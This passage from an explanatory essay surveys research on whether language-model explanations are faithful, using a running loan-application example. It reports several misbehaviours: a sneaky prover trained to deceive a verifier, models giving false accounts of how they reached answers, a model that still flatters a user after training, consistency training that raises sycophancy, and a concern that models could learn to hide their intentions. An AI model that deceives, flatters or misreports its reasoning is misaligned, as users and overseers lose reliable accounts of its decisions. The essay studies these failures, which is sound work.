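where the score is relative to the average for that problem, and any solution with a below-average score gets −1. For Ana's application, a sneaky prover might write that 40 + 6 = 46, that the lender forgives a first missed payment, and that she therefore qualifies for review. The sum is right, so the verifier has to notice the invented rule.

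Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, until they could check them as well as the original model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The verifier is a rough stand-in for the audience, and its ability affects the results. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard for people to follow when it was as powerful as the prover. The researchers caution that better settings might have fixed these problems. Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier made the verifier somewhat more robust, but a small test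 with some design flaws found no significant improvement in people's judgements.

A solution can be easy to check without describing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility ignores the prover's own reasoning. The verifier learns from the sneaky prover to catch wrong answers, but not false accounts of how the model reached right ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's textbook account of how it added 36 and 59 would therefore earn the full reward, and so would the toy lender's false story about a required income.

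### Rewarding text that predicts the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a reward. They mainly used questions with two possible answers and a planted cue, such as the user's opinion. The model answers each question with and without the cue. Another language model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning with the cue and predicts its answer without the cue.

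If the simulator predicts correctly, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it doesn't, the original model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed. Training then makes the faithful text more likely and the unfaithful text less likely. The model can keep following the cue as long as its reasoning reveals this.

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the share of influential cues that the simulator could detect on one set of logic questions rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%. The researchers combined the two rates as

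score = √(influential cues detected × harmless cues correctly dismissed)

A model that listed every cue as an influence on its answer would score 0, because the simulator would never identify a cue that had no effect. Across four sets of questions, training raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points. Training worked far better than prompting the model to reason faithfully or making it reason for longer.

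In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then gave the same answer as before. The explanation had improved, but the model still flattered the user.

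The method worked less well on other changes. For cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. On more general questions, such as the same question about a different mixture or with "most" changed to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets, that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without reading the reasoning. Training on cues also didn't carry over to the general questions.

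Training can therefore reward a model for becoming more predictable, or for learning which cues tend to sway it and acknowledging their influence when they appear. Neither requires the model to describe the steps between the cue and its answer. Writing the acknowledgment could also help make it true, since a model may be more likely to defer to the user after stating that it will.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar requirement more directly. It rewards the model for mentioning an added detail that changed the decision and for leaving out one that didn't. For example, if the lender would refuse Ana with or without a colleague's recommendation, citing the recommendation is an error. As in the hint tests, a passing mention of a decisive detail could still be enough to earn the reward.

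Both methods depend on someone knowing which detail to add or remove. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that searches for influences nobody planted. It runs a model on prompts mostly from real conversations, picks out unexpected behaviour, and changes the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The error apparently came from the names of the function's inputs, because when the system changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts.

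The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on unseen cases, prompts from a different source and planted hints, so the training carried over further than in earlier work. But they only had to answer yes or no, and training them to write open explanations gave weaker, mixed results. This makes the training less useful to Ana, who needs an explanation that includes causes she wouldn't have thought to ask about.

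### Rewarding descriptions of the model's internals

None of these rewards would penalize the story about a required income, because that story predicts every verdict. A trainer can catch it only by comparing the explanation with the steps inside the program. In the real formula, Ana's income and years at her address give a subtotal of 46. If an engineer changed the subtotal to 56 partway through the calculation, her score would become 46 and her application would go to review. A model trained to predict the results of such changes couldn't rely on a story about a different calculation.

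Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three such tasks. The models had to describe what a pattern of internal activity responds to (city names, for example), predict how replacing some of that activity would change an output, and predict how removing a hint from a question would change an answer. The researchers used existing interpretability methods to find the correct responses, then trained the models to reproduce them.

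The table shows how often explainers correctly predicted both whether the output of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, would change and what it would change to.

| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

On the first task, a trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own activity. Copying the description of the most similar known pattern scored 58.5 and needed much more data.

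Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But the closely related Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B described itself, with a score of 77.0, so the advantage may come from similarity rather than from being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works with its own internal representations and another model has to learn to translate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes evidence that an explainer can solve standard tests of this kind without access to the internals. An accurate description would be useful to the lender wherever it came from, but one based on good guesses could be wrong about an unusual case.

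The reward is also only as accurate as the methods that supply the answers. On one measure, the trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the official labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. A model that copied those errors would still earn the full reward. The researchers recommend checking such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also didn't test whether a layperson could use the descriptions, which are about internal activity and would need a lot of translation to help Ana.

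### Rewarding consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods belong to one family. Ordinary training scores each response separately, but many faults become visible only when we compare responses. They propose adding a term for consistency:

training objective = usual objective + λ × consistency

Here, λ is the weight given to consistency. The data are groups of related inputs, and the consistency score can be 0 when the model's responses to a group fit together and −1 when they don't. To test a chain of thought, testers change a factor described as decisive in the text and check whether the answer changes as the text implies. This test often requires no outside source of correct answers. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so its support comes from earlier results, including those of Li and colleagues.

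A model could also become consistent by saying very little. If it explained every refusal with "several factors together led to this decision", its decision on a changed application would never contradict the explanation. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that models might settle on overly cautious responses, and recommend continuing to reward helpful and specific ones. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

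The other way to remove a mismatch between a model's description of itself and its behaviour is to change the behaviour. Suppose the description is that the model ignores colleagues' recommendations, but it actually follows them. Training could correct the description or make the model ignore the recommendations. Pres and colleagues propose both, and an applicant might well prefer the change in behaviour. But that change wouldn't explain a decision that the old model had already made. It could also do harm if the described behaviour were bad. If the lender's model is described in its own output as refusing everyone with an income under 60 thousand, training could make that true, and Ben would lose his loan.

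### One text or two

A developer could train a model to write a single explanation that is both faithful and suited to its readers. Alternatively, the developer could leave the model's reasoning alone as a record, have a separate model adapt it for each reader, and check each version against the record.

Hase and Potts provide the best evidence for using one text. Their training made models' reasoning much more informative about planted cues, usually lowered accuracy on the questions by only 1 or 2 points, and barely changed the length of the text. But their reader was always a language model, and they didn't reward the text for suiting a novice or an expert. If a developer added a reward for approval, a false explanation could gain more reward by pleasing the reader than it lost by being unfaithful.

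To avoid the legibility tax, Kirchner and colleagues suggest having one model reason in whatever way gives the best answers and another turn that reasoning into a justification people can check. They also worry that training the reasoning itself to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions. They leave the two-model arrangement to future work, so their experiment shows the drawback of combining the two jobs but not the benefit of separating them.

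The separate account needs checking because it can leave out the most important reason, as the answers shown to users often did in Young's experiment with planted hints. Customers who see only a summary of the model's reasoning can't check the account.

Leaving the record of a model's working alone removes one reason for it to become misleading, but doesn't make it faithful. Wang and colleagues' small models learned to ignore their written working without any reward for pleasing a reader. An account adapted for a reader could match such a record perfectly and still be wrong about the model. It may also be safer to train a separate model to write the account. Kirchner and colleagues used one model for both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and they suspect this is why the helpful one got worse towards the end of each round. Li and colleagues already use a separate model, training a copy to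 explain the original, which stays unchanged.

The lender therefore needs to check the letter against both the record and the model's behaviour. Suppose the record for an approved applicant mentions a colleague's recommendation, but the letter attributes the approval to a steady income. Comparing the two texts would reveal the omission. Running the application another 30 times without the recommendation would show whether it had affected the decision, even if the record had also left it out.

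Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that such reruns are more useful than looking inside the model. They gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model. The tools often detected both the detail and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. A full investigation with repeated runs cost about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper models. At that price, a lender could investigate every refusal that an applicant disputes.
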